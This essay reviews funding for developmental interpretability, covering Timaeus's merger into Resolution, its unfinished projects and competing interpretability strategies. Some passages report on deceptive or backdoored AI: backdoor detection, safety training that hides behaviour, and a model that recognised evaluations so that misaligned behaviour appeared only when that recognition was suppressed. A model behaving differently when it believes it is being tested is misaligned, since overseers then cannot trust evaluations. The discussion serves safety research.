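In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new nonprofit with researchers from UK AISI's alignment team. The nonprofit launched as Sequent and soon changed its name to Resolution. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is the base and $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs.

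Most of this is probably not for developmental interpretability. Resolution lists five areas it might work on: scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), learning theory, heuristic arguments about what models know and how likely rare outputs are, game theory, and the "personas" that models adopt. Singular learning theory is one of three strands in the learning theory area. Some of the work on personas may also be developmental, because it includes how they vary over training. Resolution expects to start with only some of these areas, depending on which research directors join.

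Even the Timaeus part of the portfolio is not all developmental. Timaeus pointed out in early 2025 that researchers can also use singular learning theory to interpret a model without following its training. Resolution has published no split by research area, so any figure is a guess. If the five areas shared the $108 million equally, and half the money for learning theory went to studying models as they train, developmental work would get about $11 million. That would be more than double the known grants to Timaeus before the merger, though the real amount could be several times higher or lower.

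Manifund uses a different fraction, crediting Timaeus with 20% of the grant, or $32 million. That figure is a guess at how much Timaeus did to attract the money, not an estimate of how Resolution will spend it. Manifund uses the guess to calculate how well its early donors chose.

### What became of four projects

In 2024, Timaeus proposed applying λ, the local learning coefficient, to practical safety problems by measuring it for particular weights or kinds of data. It described four main projects with target dates and reported on each in its *Final update and close-out* (2026), so its plans can be compared with what it did.

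| Project | Target date | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study how a model's computation changes when a very long prompt full of examples overcomes its safety training | Early 2025 | Not attempted, though Timaeus studied related questions elsewhere |
| Study why safety training can hide a bad behaviour without removing it | May 2025 | A position paper, followed by the work on patterning |
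| Detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off | May 2025 | Not built, but someone else succeeded with a closely related measure |
| Build an evaluation that looks at how a model achieves its score | August 2025 | Not published, though some ideas went into the compression study |

None of the four produced the result the proposal described, although two contributed to published work. Timaeus had received only 12% of what it asked for, less than the $100,000 it had wanted just to finish projects that already had some funding. But a lack of money can't fully explain this, since Timaeus had about $2.5 million for 2025 from other sources. Hoogland also mentions changes in priorities in the close-out.

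The most important gap is Timaeus's unpublished evaluation project with UK AISI on telling memorisation from general ability. Timaeus had prioritised it and expected to finish by the end of March 2025. Hoogland explains that the project lost value when other researchers independently took up some of its key ideas. Dropping it may have been sensible, but funders still have no published results from it to help them judge what λ adds to ordinary tests.

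The proposal also shows that the group had already moved far from its original subject, since three of the four projects could have used finished models, without checkpoints from training. The backdoor detector's success is therefore encouraging for the mathematics, but it gives little reason to study development.

### Why funders paid, and what they doubted

Early funders relied heavily on their opinion of the team. Richardson notes that Hubinger had mentored Hoogland and so knew things about the project that other donors didn't. Endorsements from Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth also reassured Richardson. But Richardson admits to being poorly placed to judge whether the agenda will succeed, and calls the whole review "low-confidence hot takes".

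Richardson is too generous in still concluding that Timaeus had validated its central idea that phase transitions exist and matter. Timaeus itself wrote in the 2024 proposal that larger models do not go through the same sharp transitions as smaller ones, and spoke of developmental stages instead.

Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research organisation FAR.AI, supported the 2024 proposal because Timaeus had quickly built a strong team and helped to popularise the study of networks over training. He did not understand singular learning theory well enough to judge it, and was wary of elegant theories of deep learning. He thought an earlier one, the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network by a much simpler model, had explained less than people hoped. He expected that if Timaeus reached a dead end, it would recognise this and change direction. He also disclosed that he advised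 Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's office space.

Good Ventures' record of the 2025 grants gives a reason closer to Kosoy's than to the original programme's. It describes a theory of how data and architecture determine generalisation, with possible uses in alignment, and does not mention phase transitions or early warnings. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a 2025 call for proposals in 21 areas of safety research, included theoretical work on which solutions training favours, and suggested that this work might help researchers track new structure as it forms. The area was not one of the funder's favourites, and applicants had to check that their theories held in real networks. The funder preferred experiments to theory wherever experiments could answer the question.

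The grants have grown, but the later ones are not independent endorsements. Hoogland told Manifund that its public support had probably played a significant role in later fundraising. Manifund calculates that if Timaeus had been a company, a 2023 stake in it would have grown 53-fold by 2026. This shows that the first donors were good at anticipating other donors, but it doesn't measure whether the research has made AI safer.

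### Other ways to use the same researchers

Funding may now be easier to find than researchers. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending safety funding, and acknowledges that its own hiring may make this shortage worse. The main drawback of having someone work on developmental interpretability could therefore be losing the other safety work they would have done.

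Neel Nanda, who led the grokking study, now argues for judging interpretability by its usefulness for near-term safety problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead choose "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for problems expected with future ones. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially values results that would be ready in time if very capable AI arrives in two to five years.

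Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment on existing tests because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. It worked better than directions from sparse dictionaries, which the field had spent years on, and required no knowledge of the model's training history.

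A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse dictionaries, measuring progress by how accurately a dictionary with few active features could reproduce a model's activity. The team now thinks it would have learned more, sooner, by testing whether the dictionaries helped with particular tasks. Funders of work on λ face a similar risk, because researchers could spend years improving estimates of λ and finding more stages without learning whether a developer could use them. But work on training can also be tested on particular tasks. One of the proxy tasks the team suggests is preventing emergent misalignment without changing the training data, which Nadaf attempted by removing persona directions during fine-tuning.

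One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that asking for a theory of change steers people away from fundamental science, and pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The examples of Newton and Darwin are a good reason to fund some curiosity-driven work, but they don't help a funder choose between theories. Proponents of the developmental programme also volunteered a theory of change and a two-year deadline, so it is fair to judge the programme by them.

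Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes the opposite case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao wants to understand networks completely, because a fix that nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change. Gao compares behavioural tests to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and a mechanistic explanation to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. As evidence of progress, Gao cites a method of training models to have few connections. In these models, some behaviours can be explained with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas a well-known circuit for a similarly complex task in an ordinary model included over two dozen whole attention heads.

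Gao lists singular learning theory among the promising approaches, as a possible explanation of how models generalise. Developmental researchers can use Gao's argument, but they would compete with circuit researchers for the same support. One critic replied that no one could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that an answer about one part is never certain, because the rest might contain hidden structure that invalidates it. This critic still wanted ambitious work in the research portfolio because it seemed more likely to apply to future systems.

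Behavioural evaluation is the cheapest alternative and remains hard to outperform. Barez and colleagues report that instructing a model in its prompt often controls its behaviour better than altering its internals.

| Approach | Expected time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deceptive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental, to explain how mechanisms form | Long | Low | Unknown |
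| Across time, to forecast and control training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |

These ratings are judgements, and two of the raters, Stella Biderman and Naomi Saphra, have argued publicly for studying training. Even so, the survey rates the explanatory programme as slow and hard to scale, without the compensating advantage it attributes to ambitious work. The "unknown" rating matters a lot because Hubinger wanted to watch training mainly to catch deception before a model could hide it. Barez and colleagues leave open how to divide resources between the approaches.

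### Time, automation and access

The programme took about two and a half years to get from its founding post to patterning in small models. If AI systems become dangerously capable within the next two or three years, a theory that needs another two and a half years before its first large test will probably arrive too late. Resolution says such systems may come within a few years, and describes the challenge of influencing frontier training that soon as "immense". Short timelines favour methods that developers can already try during fine-tuning. If such systems are ten or more years away, a better theory of generalisation is a much stronger investment, because it might still apply after today's models are obsolete.

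AI could shorten the wait for results, and Resolution is counting on this. Its founders cited improved coding agents and AI's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as signs that automated alignment research may now be feasible. They think theory is especially suited to automation because a proof can rule out false leads that would otherwise take many experiments to check. They are less confident that AI can choose good definitions or worthwhile experiments, and warn that mistakes of judgement may be hard to catch.

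AI agents could save a theory group a lot of money, since about 75% of the $670,000 budget was for researchers and other staff and only 8% was for computing. But they would do little to reduce the computing needed for a large training run. They could also search thousands of curves for anything that happened to change at the same time as an ability, which would give funders even more reason to require researchers to record predictions in advance.

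More funding can't easily get researchers access to the models and training details they need. Barez and colleagues say that training checkpoints and details of the optimisation process are hard to obtain. Resolution expects that companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with outsiders who lack strong security, or may not be free to share them at all. It chose to stay independent partly so that it could speak out if alignment proves very difficult, but this means it needs a company's cooperation to test anything on a frontier training run.

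### Three separate budgets

Saphra's advice to repeat an analysis at several checkpoints deserves support now, and ordinary interpretability grants can cover most of the cost. The code already exists, so running an analysis on 20 public checkpoints mainly requires 20 times as much computing as running it once. For many attention and probing studies, that computing costs little compared with a researcher's salary. Repeating a very expensive analysis, such as measuring susceptibilities, would be a poor use of money.

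Saving the checkpoints is also affordable. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints would need 64 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $15,000 a year, less than 1% of what it cost to train Olmo 3. Saving everything needed to resume training would take several times as much space, but developers could do this for fewer checkpoints.

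The existing evidence justifies this budget. By studying checkpoints, researchers learned why class-selective neurons exist and found that many of the heads behind few-shot learning began as induction heads. Neither finding depended on singular learning theory. Funders should reconsider only if a large set of studies found that examining checkpoints as well as the final model hardly ever changed a conclusion.

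Dedicated theory needs a separate budget and stronger evidence. The work so far justifies keeping a modest group, because researchers have used λ to find a circuit that nobody had described and patterning to change what small models learn. For example, a group of 20 to 30 people would need $6 million to $9 million a year at Timaeus's 2025 cost per head, though Resolution pays more than most nonprofits. Some of this money should go to people outside Resolution to try to replicate its results and compare its methods with simpler ones. Resolution plans to spend a small part of its grant on outside alignment research, but independent critics should not have to rely on Resolution for funding.

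The theory would deserve a larger budget if λ predicted a change in a model with billions of weights before it happened, or if patterning outperformed a simple rule for choosing data at that scale. If the theory kept explaining results only afterwards, or added nothing to measures that need less compute, Gleave's comparison with the neural tangent kernel would look right. Funders could then move the money to other theories of generalisation and still support research on checkpoints.

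Large controlled training runs cost by far the most. Eighty runs like Olmo 3's would cost $220 million, more than Resolution's entire grant. Smaller runs are more realistic. If cost is proportional to weights multiplied by training tokens, pretraining a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues' would cost roughly $50,000 at Olmo 3's rates, and 80 such runs would cost about $4 million. This crude estimate leaves out staff and failed runs, but it suggests a foundation could pay for a proper test on models with several billion weights.

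It should do so only after an internal monitor has beaten behavioural tests in the much cheaper fine-tuning trial. Success there would justify a set of pretraining runs at this scale, including harmless ones to measure false alarms. The next step would have to happen inside a frontier company, since Resolution has ruled out doing large training runs. A company could begin by recording a few internal measures during a run it was already paying for, without acting on them. This would add little to the cost of the run, so it requires much less evidence than pausing or changing the training. No result so far would justify pausing a frontier run solely because λ changed.
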